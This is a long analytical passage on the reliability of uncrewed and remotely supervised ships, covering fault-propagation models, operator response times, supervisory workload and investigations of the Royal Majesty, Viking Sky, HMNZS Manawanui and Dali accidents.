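A Petri net describes the order in which events can happen. Its places represent conditions, and its transitions represent events. A token in a place means the condition holds. When every place leading into a transition has a token, the transition can fire and put tokens in the places that follow. For the missed boat, tokens in "boat ahead" and "glare on the water" would allow the transition "detector stops reporting" to fire. After the tracker deletes the boat, one token would go to the collision avoidware software and another to the operator's display. A Petri net therefore shows clearly where a fault forks, but in its basic form it is not much use for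 calculating with uncertain probabilities.

A dynamic Bayesian network is better than an ordinary one for modelling how faults develop over time. It repeats the ordinary network for successive moments, an hour apart in this study, and adds arrows from each moment to the next. A component that works now and has a constant failure rate λ will still work after a time Δt with probability e^(−λΔt). Luo and colleagues gave the vessel's lidar, a laser range sensor, a failure rate of 0.00112 per hour, so it has a 2.7% chance of failing within 24 hours. Arrows in a Bayesian network may not form a loop, but repeating the network allows feedback, because an effect at one moment can influence its own cause at the next.

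Luo and colleagues first listed the ways parts can pass faults to one another and drew them as a Petri net. They then turned each place into a node and each path through a transition into an arrow, and merged the result with a conventional model of the vessel. Their example was a small USV surveying an inland lake for 24 hours without human intervention. Its network has 39 nodes: 14 for hardware components, seven for software modules, 11 for faults that software and actuators show in operation, two for the wind and water flow relative to the vessel, four for the main subsystems, and one for the mission as a whole.

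The 11 nodes for faults in operation distinguish the model from others. For each software module, Luo and colleagues separated a fault in the module itself, such as a coding error, from a wrong output, which can also result from bad data. The two nodes for wind and water complete a loop. An actuator that responds wrongly changes the vessel's motion and therefore the wind and flow it meets, which affects what its sensors measure.

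| Model of the 24-hour survey | Probability of completing the mission |
|---|---|
| Software and hardware modelled separately | 0.820 |
| Faults can spread, but without the loop through wind and water | 0.762 |
| Faults can spread, including the loop | 0.759 |

The probability of a failed mission is 18% when software and hardware are modelled separately and 24% when they are linked, so the separate model misses a quarter of the failures. Nearly all of the difference comes from faults passing forwards from sensors through software to the actuators, and the loop accounts for less than a twentieth of it.

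A second comparison shows the effect of the links more clearly. Luo and colleagues took an earlier hardware-only model of an intelligent ship, in which the reliability of autonomous navigation was 0.844, and added five software modules and the links through which faults could spread to and from them. Reliability fell to 0.793. Each module had only a 0.0001 probability of failing by itself, so all five together could hardly account for a loss of more than 0.0005. The actual loss was about 100 times larger, so almost all of it must have come through the links.

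The separate model is also a poor guide to which components a designer should fix. To see which mattered most, Luo and colleagues raised the failure rate of each hardware component by 20% and made equivalent changes to the software. The millimetre-wave radar, lidar, navigation system, propulsion system, and decision-making and execution software had the most influence. The separate model understated the importance of the lidar and radar, which are at the start of long chains.

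I would not put much weight on the figure of 0.759 itself.

The comparison between the models is sounder because both use the same inputs. Some of those inputs are weak. The hardware failure rates came from reliability handbooks and published studies, and the software rates from typical test reports and the literature. For the probability that one fault causes another, Luo and colleagues combined the available data with the judgement of three experts, who together had 59% of the weight. They also listed the failure rate of the decision-making software as 0.134 per hour and used such rates directly as the probability that a module is faulty. Taken literally, that rate would give the module only a 4% chance of running for 24 hours without failing.

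To test how much such uncertainty matters, Luo and colleagues varied the software failure probabilities by 30% either way. The result ranged from 0.717 to 0.804, a wider range than the gap between the linked and separate models. They also allowed for unknown causes by giving each subsystem an extra failure probability of between 0.0001 and 0.001, which hardly changed the result. This shows only that small unknown causes have small effects, though they took it as a sign of robustness. A shared cause that nobody had thought of could be much larger.

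Dependence between failures can raise or lower reliability. Suppose a vessel needs two parts that each fail one time in ten. Both work 81% of the time if they fail independently, but 90% of the time if they always fail together, because the failures overlap. Dependence has the opposite effect when the two parts are backups and only one has to work. Both fail one time in 100 if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they always fail together. The cross-check and the remote operator are backups, so dependence lowers reliability in their case.

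The model leaves out delays and the operator, both of which matter for remote intervention. It treats each component as either working or failed, so it has no natural way to represent a correct command that arrives 90 seconds late.

### The time condition

Written out in full, the condition that the required time must be shorter than the available time is:

noticing + understanding + deciding + link delay + vessel response < available time

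At 12 knots a vessel covers about 6.2 metres a second, so it travels about 123 metres for every 20 seconds on the left-hand side and about 370 metres for every 60 seconds.

An analyst can easily count the turn twice. In the missed-boat example, the available time of 97 seconds ends at the last point where the vessel can begin its 600-metre turn, so "vessel response" should include only the short lag before the vessel starts to turn. If the available time is instead measured up to the collision, it is 194 seconds, and vessel response must also include the 97 seconds spent covering the final 600 metres. Both methods give the same margin, but mixing them creates an error of 97 seconds.

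Suppose the operator takes 40 seconds to notice the boat on a camera image, 20 to understand that the automation has lost track of it and 10 to decide on a turn. The link adds two seconds and the steering five. The total is 77 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds, or 123 metres, to spare. At 16 knots the vessel would cover the 600 metres in 73 seconds and the operator would be too late, even if it needed no more room to turn at that speed. Slowing to 6 knots when the sensor data are doubtful would double the available time to 194 seconds.

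People do not take the same time on every occasion, however, so a comparison of two single numbers can be misleading. Suppose 77 seconds is only the median, and the required time follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. With a spread parameter of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses would take between 47 and 127 seconds. The probability of being too late is:

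P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / 77) / 0.5)

T is the available time in seconds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 97 seconds available, the operator would be late 32% of the time, even though the median case leaves 20 seconds to spare. With 194 seconds, the operator would be late 3% of the time. If the detector lost the boat at 700 metres, leaving 16 seconds, the operator would almost always be late.

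These numbers are again illustrative, and realistic ones have to come from simulator experiments and experts' estimates. But the calculation shows why it is wrong to give the operator a fixed 0.1 probability of a miss in a Bayesian network. That probability depends on the time available, and the fault that hides the boat may also use up that time.

### How many vessels one person can supervise

An operator with several vessels may be busy with one when another needs help, and the wait counts towards the required time. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it together with neglect time, which is roughly how long a robot can manage without attention. In the form given by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity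 in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of uncrewed aircraft, the formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring a vehicle back to acceptable performance. If a vessel can run alone for 18 minutes and each intervention takes two minutes, the fan-out is 18 / 2 + 1 = 10 vessels. While the operator deals with one vessel, the other nine run alone, and the operator returns to each just as its 18 minutes run out.

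This leaves the operator no time to rest, think or deal with anything unexpected. Cummings and Mitchell cited several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could supervise seven vessels. The MUNIN project planned for each operator to check six ships for ten minutes each every hour, which gives a fan-out of exactly six (50 / 10 + 1) and fills the whole hour. A 70% limit would allow four ships. An operator can interrupt a routine check to answer an alarm, but the checks would then fall behind.

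The simple formula also assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell identified three kinds of delay. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another. It may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, which they called a loss of situation awareness. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they counted this as part of the interaction time. Adding the other two gives:

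fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of four minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from ten to 18 / (2 + 4) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to operators supervising simulated military drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the largest source of delay. More automation helped, but capacity was still 36% lower in a highly automated system that should have spared the operator most of the queues. They described the formula as giving an upper limit on the number of vehicles a person could control, not an exact prediction.

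Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, gave a reason why even interaction time is not a fixed property of the vehicle. It includes the time an operator spends choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two tasks take longer as the number of robots grows, so each extra robot makes all the others slower to serve. Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated neglect time by measuring how long simulated robots ran before getting stuck. Real users stepped in earlier, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get out of trouble. Operators of autonomous vessels may well do the same, at least until they learn what the automation can handle.

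The most serious weakness of fan-out for a remote operation centre is that it assumes vessels need help independently of each other. Suppose each of ten vessels needs an urgent takeover once in 500 hours. If these events are independent, the chance that a second vessel needs help within 97 seconds of the first is about one in 2,000. If one urgent takeover in 20 instead has a cause shared by all ten vessels, such as a faulty software update or low sun over the area where they are working, overlapping demands are about 100 times as common. An operator who needs 77 seconds per vessel, and has 97 seconds for all of them, can help only one in time.

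The calculated fan-out would hardly change, because such events are too rare to affect the average neglect time or interaction time. Fan-out is reasonable for estimating routine workload, but a centre also needs to know how many vessels could need help at once and what the others will do while they wait. A vessel that can stop safely by itself may be able to wait ten minutes, but not one that continues at 12 knots towards a boat it cannot detect. Adding a second operator would let the centre help only one more of these vessels in time.

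### Estimates of the operator's reliability

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will perform a task correctly. Engineers developed many of its methods for nuclear power stations, where operators work from detailed procedures. They are harder to apply to remote operators because there are very few records of such operators at work. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* that expert judgement has been the main source of data.

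In *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimated the human reliability of operating a remotely controlled ship with nobody on board as 0.888, which implies a failure about one time in nine. Their method, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), uses the operator's working conditions to judge how much control the person has over the situation, from "scrambled" (acting almost at random) to "strategic" (planning well ahead). They used a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of each level of control, and a technique called evidential reasoning to combine uncertain expert opinions.

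The success probability of 0.888 comes from expert opinion rather than observed operations, so its three decimal places suggest more precision than it has. The figure may still be useful for comparing two designs of remote operation centre, if the same experts judge both, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a particular ship is safe.

The operator's reliability also depends on whether the 0.888 applies to one intervention or a whole voyage. If it were the probability of getting one intervention right, and a voyage required ten independent interventions, the operator would get through all ten without an error only 30% of the time. If it applied to the whole voyage, the operator would be far more reliable. The corresponding failure probability of 0.112 cannot replace the 0.1 assumed in the missed-boat chain, although the two are very close, because it is a general figure for remote operation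 and the chain needs the probability of missing a boat that has disappeared from the display.

Cheng and colleagues instead built a Bayesian network from observations of people. In their experiment, 32 participants supervised a simulated passenger ferry and had to take over when two boats were on a collision course with it. The experimental conditions became the causes in the network, and the team used a statistical test to decide where to draw the arrows. Three conditions significantly affected whether participants took over in time: the time available, the complexity of the task and whether the system gave a warning. The team calculated each probability by dividing the number of trials with a given outcome by the total number of trials under the same conditions.

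For complex tasks, the network gives a probability of 0.31 that the operator fails to take over in time. With 20 seconds available, the failure probability was 0.25 with a warning and 1 without. With 60 seconds, it was zero in both cases. The 0.31 is the average of these four values, so it depends on the experimenters' choice to give equal weight to 20-second and 60-second emergencies, and to emergencies with and without a warning. The same data would give 0.63 if every emergency allowed only 20 seconds, and zero if every emergency allowed 60.

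The zero needs as much caution as the 0.31. The table for timely takeovers contains only the values 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, which suggests just a few trials for each combination of conditions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that having so little data makes the probabilities uncertain. If four people out of four succeed, the true failure rate could still easily be one in five, because at that rate all four would succeed 41% of the time. The ferry was also only 8.4 metres long and moved at 3 knots, covering about 93 metres in a minute. A loaded cargo ship at 12 knots would cover four times that distance and take much more of the minute to respond to the command.

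## Accidents on crewed ships: how one fault spread and when people noticed

Unlike the volunteers on the simulated ferry, crews on an ordinary passage usually have no reason to expect that something will go wrong. Accident reports show how far a fault can then spread before anyone understands it. Investigators establish each step from recorded data, equipment tests and interviews. The crews of the four ships described here could walk to a pump and restart it, which a remote operator cannot do.

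### Royal Majesty: 33 hours on estimated positions

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the accident to the cable from the ship's satellite positioning (GPS) antenna, which began to separate at a connection about 52 minutes into the voyage. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position, compass heading and speed, with no satellite fix to correct for sideways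 drift.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main bridge console. It also marked the positions it was sending to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the data would check whether they were valid. The industry standard for connecting such instruments had no agreed way for this kind of receiver to report that it was using dead reckoning. The autopilot therefore steered to keep the estimated positions on the planned route while the wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

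An alarm should have alerted the crew to this. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm did not sound.

Comparing the ship's position with its Loran-C receiver would have exposed the error early. Loran-C fixes a position from radio stations on land, and the ship's navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, an average of about half a knot. If the drift was steady, an alarm set to sound when the systems differed by two miles would have gone off about four hours after the cable failed, 29 hours before the grounding. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time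 and could not compare them.

The officers' checks had the same weakness, because they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but took the positions from the GPS receiver. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the physical evidence, because if the ship drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off its route by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

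That evening, there were several signs that the ship was in the wrong place:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye.
- From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports but did nothing further.
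- At about 20:42, the crew of a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far to the west of the lanes. They got no useful reply.
- At about 21:45 and again at 22:00, the master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it, but had checked the GPS and "was on track".
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead.

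At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. He had the two receivers checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles.

The depth sounder could have given the officers as much as 40 minutes' warning. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting used in port.

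The crew's past experience helps explain their confidence. Earlier GPS faults had made the radar map jump about and had usually set off the loud position alarm. The officers had come to treat that alarm as their main source of information about the receiver, and if it didn't sound, they took that as evidence that the receiver was working. The NTSB called this habit "primary/backup inversion", a term from earlier research on aircraft cockpits. The owner had moved the antenna four months before the accident to cure the earlier faults. The cable then ran where people could trip over it, although the investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose.

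### Viking Sky: alarms that cleared

The crew of the cruise ship Viking Sky had audible warnings. On 23 March 2019, the ship was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, when it lost all electrical power and therefore propulsion and steering. It drifted to within an estimated ship's length of the rocks. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) attributes the power loss to too little lubricating oil in the tanks of all the running diesel generators, combined with the ship's pitching and rolling.

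An engine's oil pump draws oil from near the bottom of the tank. If the oil level is low and the ship rolls far enough, the oil runs to one side and the pump sucks air. Oil pressure falls, and the engine shuts itself down before its bearings are damaged. The same oil level may cause no trouble in calm water.

gCaptain's *Viking River Cruise Ship and Chemical Tanker Collide Near Antwerp*, an article mainly about another accident, summarises the interim findings. They include 18 alarms for low oil level or volume between 05:00 and 09:04 that morning, about one every 14 minutes, and each alarm cleared. An alarm that comes and goes as the ship rolls could mean that the tank needs oil or only that the oil is moving about. In this case the oil was both low and moving, and the movement made the low level dangerous.

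The first generator shut down at 13:45, and the last ones running stopped at 13:58. The fault had been detectable for almost nine hours, but the blackout came only 13 minutes after the first shutdown. The remedy during the morning was to add oil, whereas the engineers now had to recover the ship from a blackout in a storm, which took them 39 minutes, according to NSIA.

A ship has several generators so that it can keep running if one fails. On the Viking Sky, the low oil levels and the storm affected all the generators in use, so the spare capacity gave little protection. Each engine's automatic shutdown also put the ship at risk in order to protect the engine.

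In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the country's shipping regulator, agreed that too little oil had caused the blackout but declined to endorse some of the investigators' other conclusions and recommendations.

### HMNZS Manawanui and confusion about automation mode

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, was mapping a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, according to the navy's final Court of Inquiry (Crisp, 2025, *Final sinking report finds additional causes*). The crew were preparing to turn right, but the ship did not respond.

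HMNZS Manawanui's autopilot was still engaged and holding the ship on its heading. The crew tried to change course with the controls for the azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer the ship, but the controls had no effect in autopilot mode, according to gCaptain. The crew mistakenly concluded that the thruster controls had failed, the head of the navy said in New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). They did not check whether the ship was under manual control, according to a summary of the inquiry cited in ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*.

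The ship hit the reef at 11 knots, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*, so it had nearly doubled its speed from 6 knots. It sank the next day. All 75 people on board escaped. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* puts the whole incident at 12 minutes. The reef was less than five minutes away because the ship was accelerating from 6 knots, so much of the 12 minutes must have come after the first impact.

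Mode confusion means that a person believes an automated system is in one mode when it is in another, which can happen even when the equipment is working properly. On the Manawanui, the officers planned to steer by hand but the mode had not changed, while on the Royal Majesty they did not notice that the mode had changed by itself. In both cases, they interpreted what happened next to fit their mistaken belief.

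This makes mode confusion hard to correct by trial and error. When the autopilot is on and the thruster controls have no effect, the controls seem broken, so each failed attempt would have looked to the Manawanui's crew like more evidence of a fault in them. Only a different kind of check, such as looking at the autopilot's status or switching it off, could have distinguished the two explanations. The delay mattered because the correct remedy was much quicker than repairing a thruster.

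The interim inquiry attributed the grounding to a series of human errors. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) identified 12 further contributing factors. The forgotten autopilot was therefore a direct cause of the accident but does not fully explain it.

### Dali: four minutes and nine seconds

The container ship Dali, 984 feet long, left its berth in Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024. It had two local pilots on board. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) includes a timeline accurate to the second:

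| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | Low-voltage power fails, 3,200 feet from the bridge at 8.9 knots |
| 01:25:08 | The main engine shuts down |
| 01:25:47 | The helmsman reports a swing to the right with the helm hard to the left |
| 01:25:58 | The electrician restores low-voltage power |
| 01:25:59 | The senior pilot phones to have the bridge closed to traffic |
| 01:27:04 | Both high-voltage and low-voltage power fail |
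| 01:27:36 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
| 01:27:56 | An engineer restarts the generators' fuel pump |
| 01:28:21 | Police stop traffic onto the bridge |
| 01:29:09 | The ship strikes a bridge pier at 6.4 knots |

The bridge collapsed, killing six of the seven road workers who were on it.

The first blackout began when one signal wire among thousands lost contact with its connector. A label sleeve covered too much of the wire's metal end, so the wire had never gone fully in. The loss of contact opened a circuit breaker, which cut the supply to the low-voltage system. The power management system raised no alarm beforehand because the loss of contact gave it the same input as a crew member turning the breaker's switch to "open", which is a normal command rather than a fault.

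Low-voltage power ran the steering pumps, most of the lights and the pump that supplied the main engine with cooling water. The engine was set to stop automatically when cooling water pressure fell, and it did so eight seconds after the blackout. Someone on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm. The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect the crew to do this in the dark with many other alarms sounding.

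The pilot asked whether the ship still had steering. The second mate and the helmsman said it did, but none of the three steering pumps had power, so the rudder could not move. About 20 seconds later, the helmsman noticed the ship was turning the wrong way. Even after the pumps were running again, the rudder had little effect because the stopped propeller was no longer pushing water past it.

The first blackout led to the second through a separate problem in the fuel supply. Two diesel generators were drawing fuel from a "flushing pump" meant for cleaning out the pipes. The pumps designed for this job would have restarted automatically after a power cut, but the flushing pump had to be restarted by hand, two decks below the engine control room. It stopped at 01:25:00, and the generators ran for about two more minutes on falling fuel pressure before the power management system disconnected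 them.

Low-voltage power returned at 01:25:58, and for just over a minute somebody could have stopped the fault from spreading by restarting the pump before the generators faltered. When the chief engineer and electrician eventually sent a man to do it, he took about 20 seconds. But the engineers first had to work out why the lights had gone off, and the NTSB judged that they restored power promptly. Preventing the second blackout would also not have restarted the main engine, and the investigators concluded that the crew's efforts were ineffective because the ship lost propulsion so close to the bridge.

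There was a clearer warning the day before, on 25 March, when the ship lost power twice in port. The second blackout happened because the flushing pump did not restart. The crew restarted it manually and kept the same arrangement for departure. They also switched to the other of the ship's two transformers, which had been out of use for at least seven months and whose breaker depended on the loose wire.

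Staff ashore had many chances to discover the pump arrangement, but the crew used the pump this way for at least seven months without the managers realising it. The operating company, Synergy, could monitor the ship's equipment live over a satellite link, and its experts were in touch with the crew at least once a day. Its managers inspected the ship twice a year, usually for more than a week. One inspection report included a photograph of the flushing pump's gauges registering pressure, but the inspection checklist covered the generators' proper fuel pumps and not the flushing pump.

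This is probably the most relevant detail in the four accidents for a remote operation centre. The managers had live data, regular conversations and a photograph, but apparently nothing prompted them to consider these together. Sending more data ashore does not help much if the people there assume that the ship is running as its designers intended.

### The same faults seen from ashore

Nobody ashore was controlling any of these ships, so any claim about what a remote operator would have seen or done is an inference. Such claims also depend on how designers would have arranged the sensors and displays for remote operation.

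| Ship | First available sign | When trouble became unmistakable | Work that needed hands on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | A one-second chirp and two small codes, 33 hours before grounding | About five minutes before grounding | Reconnecting the cable, though not changing course |
| Viking Sky | An oil alarm nine hours before the blackout | 13 minutes before the blackout | Adding oil and restarting generators |
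| Manawanui | The autopilot's status, before the attempted turn | Less than five minutes before impact | None to switch off the autopilot |
| Dali | A blackout in port the day before | Four minutes before impact | Restarting the fuel pump and releasing the anchor |

The faults spread at very different speeds, but all four crews had only minutes left once the trouble was unmistakable. If a slow fault gives no warning, nearly all of the hours available for a response can pass before anyone begins to respond, leaving the operator with about as little time as in a sudden blackout.

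Of these accidents, a remote operator could most easily have prevented the Royal Majesty's, because the crew simply didn't know where the ship was and a single change of course would have kept it safe. If the operator's display had used the same GPS receiver, it would have shown the ship exactly on its planned route, as the officers' did. But with a second position source, or the raw radar picture laid over the chart, the operator could have seen that the coastline was in the wrong place. Software ashore might also have read the "invalid" mark that the autopilot ignored.

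The operator would also have lacked the lookouts, whose sightings of lights and discoloured water were the best evidence that evening. A camera might have captured the red lights, but somebody would have had to look at the picture and wonder about them. The second officer heard the lookouts' reports in person and still trusted the map, so there is little reason to think the same information would have been more persuasive on a screen.

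In the Viking Sky case, an engineer ashore might have been better placed to notice that all the running generators had the same problem, because the engineer could have seen the 18 alarms on one graph instead of hearing them one at a time. But if nobody had been on board, that engineer could not have added oil unless the designers had provided a remotely controlled supply. The remaining choice would have been to keep the ship out of the storm or turn back before reaching Hustadvika, a decision needed hours before the first engine stopped.

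If Manawanui had been uncrewed, the problem could have been corrected without anyone aboard, but it might have been harder to diagnose. An operator ashore would have had to consider a third explanation for the ship's failure to respond, that the command had been lost or delayed on the communication link. Remote operation also adds control modes that an operator can confuse. The autopilot, the shore centre or a person near the vessel may have control, and an order from anywhere else may have no effect.

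A remote operator of the Dali might have seen little during the blackout. Three seconds in, the ship's voyage data recorder stopped recording speed, steering and engine data because that part of it had no backup power. A data feed to shore could fail in the same way. The ship's automatic identification broadcasts continued, so the operator would at least have seen its position and heading. Breakers that reset automatically would have shortened the first blackout from 58 seconds to about 10, without needing an electrician. The anchor would have been harder to automate on the ship as built. A crewman on the bow could not open its brake at the first attempt, and the ship was seconds from the pier when the anchor finally dropped.

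The most useful action that night was the pilot's call, which lasted about seven seconds. Police had stopped traffic onto the bridge 48 seconds before the collision. A remote operator with a working telephone could have made the same call, if they had accepted early that the ship was beyond control. Warning people in the vessel's path can therefore still work after every command to the vessel has failed, though that night no warning reached the road workers in time.

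### One hundred accidents without their crews

Four accidents chosen because they are instructive cannot show whether removing crews would make shipping safer overall. In *Towards the Assessment of Potential Impact of Unmanned Vessels on Maritime Transportation Safety* (2017), Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala tried to answer that question by applying a what-if analysis to each of 100 reports of accidents on conventional ships. They asked whether the accident would have been more or less likely if the ship had been unmanned and then, assuming it had happened anyway, whether the consequences would have been better or worse.

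Without a crew, navigational accidents such as collisions and groundings would probably become less frequent. But the accidents that did happen could have much worse consequences, particularly non-navigational ones such as fires and structural failures. A crew can fight a fire, close a valve or pump out water while the damage is still small. On an unmanned ship, even a minor fire could destroy the ship if a fixed extinguishing system did not put it out.

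This distinction is useful because arguments about autonomous ships often rest on the first question alone, on the reasoning that if human error contributes to most accidents, ships without people would have far fewer. The second question is also about what the crew does after something has gone wrong. Its answer can differ for property and for lives, since an unmanned ship has no crew to injure and could suffer a worse loss of property while causing fewer deaths.

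The method's weakness is that each answer depends on how the analyst imagines the unmanned ship. If the Royal Majesty's unmanned replacement had two independent position receivers and software that compared them, the grounding would have been much less likely. If it had the original receiver and autopilot, it would have drifted onto the same shoal, with no lookouts to report the lights. An analyst could defend either answer. The Dali's loose wire would have been just as loose on an unmanned ship, but the result would have depended on whether the designers had included any pump that had to be restarted by hand.

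The researchers also had to work from 100 reports of accidents on crewed ships, which could not include a collision caused by a lost data link or by one operator receiving alarms from three vessels at once. The study can therefore indicate which existing kinds of accident might become rarer, but not how many new ones would replace them. Its results are best read as structured expert judgement about the direction of change rather than a forecast of accident rates.

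### How the accident model shapes the findings

An accident report also reflects its authors' idea of what an accident is. Many investigators picture a chain of events passing through a series of failed barriers. In the best-known version, by the psychologist James Reason, each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

The Royal Majesty fits this picture easily. Seven barriers failed before the ship grounded: the chirp, the display codes, the position alarm, the hourly plots, the depth alarm, the buoys and the lookouts. If each had failed independently one time in ten, the chance of all seven failing would have been one in ten million.

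But several of the barriers depended on the same receiver. The position alarm compared two estimates made from the same inputs, and the hourly plots copied the receiver's output. The chief officer accepted the wrong buoy because it appeared where GPS had led him to expect one, and for the same reason the second officer claimed to have seen the next buoy. The master sensibly asked questions, but the answers ultimately came from the GPS display. An investigator who lists the failed barriers will miss these connections unless they look for them.

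CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP to past accidents. Leveson set out the procedure in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). The analyst gathers the facts, then draws the control structure that was meant to prevent the accident. For each controller, from the autopilot to the company, the analyst examines what it was responsible for, what it did and why that made sense given the information available to it. The analyst then looks for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice, and finally makes recommendations.

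Applied to the Dali, this approach would give the company's managers a central place. They were responsible for ensuring that crews used suitable fuel pumps, and the feedback they received did not correct their belief that crews were doing so. A conventional investigation can reach such conclusions too, and the NTSB did find Synergy's oversight inadequate. However, its formal statement of probable cause begins with the loose wire. The statement also names the failure to protect the bridge and to warn the workers, but it does not mention the flushing pump or the company's oversight. Someone who read only that statement would not learn that months of remote monitoring had missed an unsafe practice.

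A designer of remotely operated ships who focuses on the chain of events might choose better connectors and more frequent inspections. One who focuses on the control structure might ask how anyone ashore would know that a crew, or the software that replaces it, had started using a backup routinely. Both steps are worth taking, but the second would also guard against faults unrelated to wiring.

CAST's findings about organizations are harder to test than findings about equipment. On the Dali, investigators could test the first fault in the chain directly. The breaker closed when engineers reconnected the wire, and when they pulled it out again, the breaker opened and the ship blacked out without an alarm, as it had on the night of the accident. Investigators can't test "inadequate oversight" this way. A CAST analyst can show that a company lacked certain feedback, but usually has to argue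 that the feedback would have changed what people did. Like STPA, CAST also gives no probabilities to help a reader decide which flaw to fix first.

### Hindsight and the missing recoveries

Readers of an accident report know how it ended, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The red lights on Nantucket look like an obvious warning in a list of signs that the Royal Majesty was off course, but to an officer confident of his position, they were a few distant lights among the many things a lookout might report in a four-hour watch.

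Some of the NTSB's conclusions are open to this criticism. The report lists what the second officer should have done, from changing the radar's range to calling the master. Most of these actions are basic seamanship, and his false report about the buoy is hard to excuse. But the list does not explain why an experienced officer thought none of them was necessary. The report's discussion of how convincing the map display was explains this better.

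The same investigators avoided hindsight by asking what the fishing boat's radio call would have meant to someone who did not yet know about the error. The call gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, and it did not sound urgent, so they decided that it was reasonable for him not to answer. The Viking Sky's oil alarms should be judged the same way. To tell whether 18 alarms were an obvious warning, one would have to know how many other alarms the engineers received that morning and how often low-oil alarms had cleared without trouble on earlier voyages.

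Hindsight can make intervention by a remote operator look easier than it would be. The decisive item on a recorded display is easy to find once the accident has shown where to look. A fair assessment would also consider the other items on the screen and the false alarms of the previous weeks.

A second bias is that investigations tend to cover faults that people failed to stop. When an engineer tops up an oil tank after the first alarm, or an officer notices "DR" on a receiver and tightens a cable, usually no one writes a report. Accident files therefore provide little evidence of how often crews succeed, though they contain a good deal about how crews fail.

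Some invented figures show how much this matters for the 100-accident study. Suppose 1,000 dangerous faults develop in a fleet each year and crews stop 990 of them. The other ten become accidents, and investigators find human error in eight. If remote operators and automation replaced the crews and stopped only 970 of the same faults, the fleet would have 30 accidents a year, even if none involved human error. Someone who read only the original ten accident reports could instead conclude that removing the crews would prevent up to eight accidents.

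Near-miss reports and equipment logs could fill part of this gap if someone examines them even when nothing serious has happened. The Dali's blackouts in port are a rare case of successful recoveries on the public record. The crew restored power both times, but the NTSB described how only because the ship hit a bridge the next day. If the wire had held until the ship was out at sea, the engineer's restart of the flushing pump on 25 March would probably have been another success missing from accident files.

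## Collisions of uncrewed vessels under human supervision

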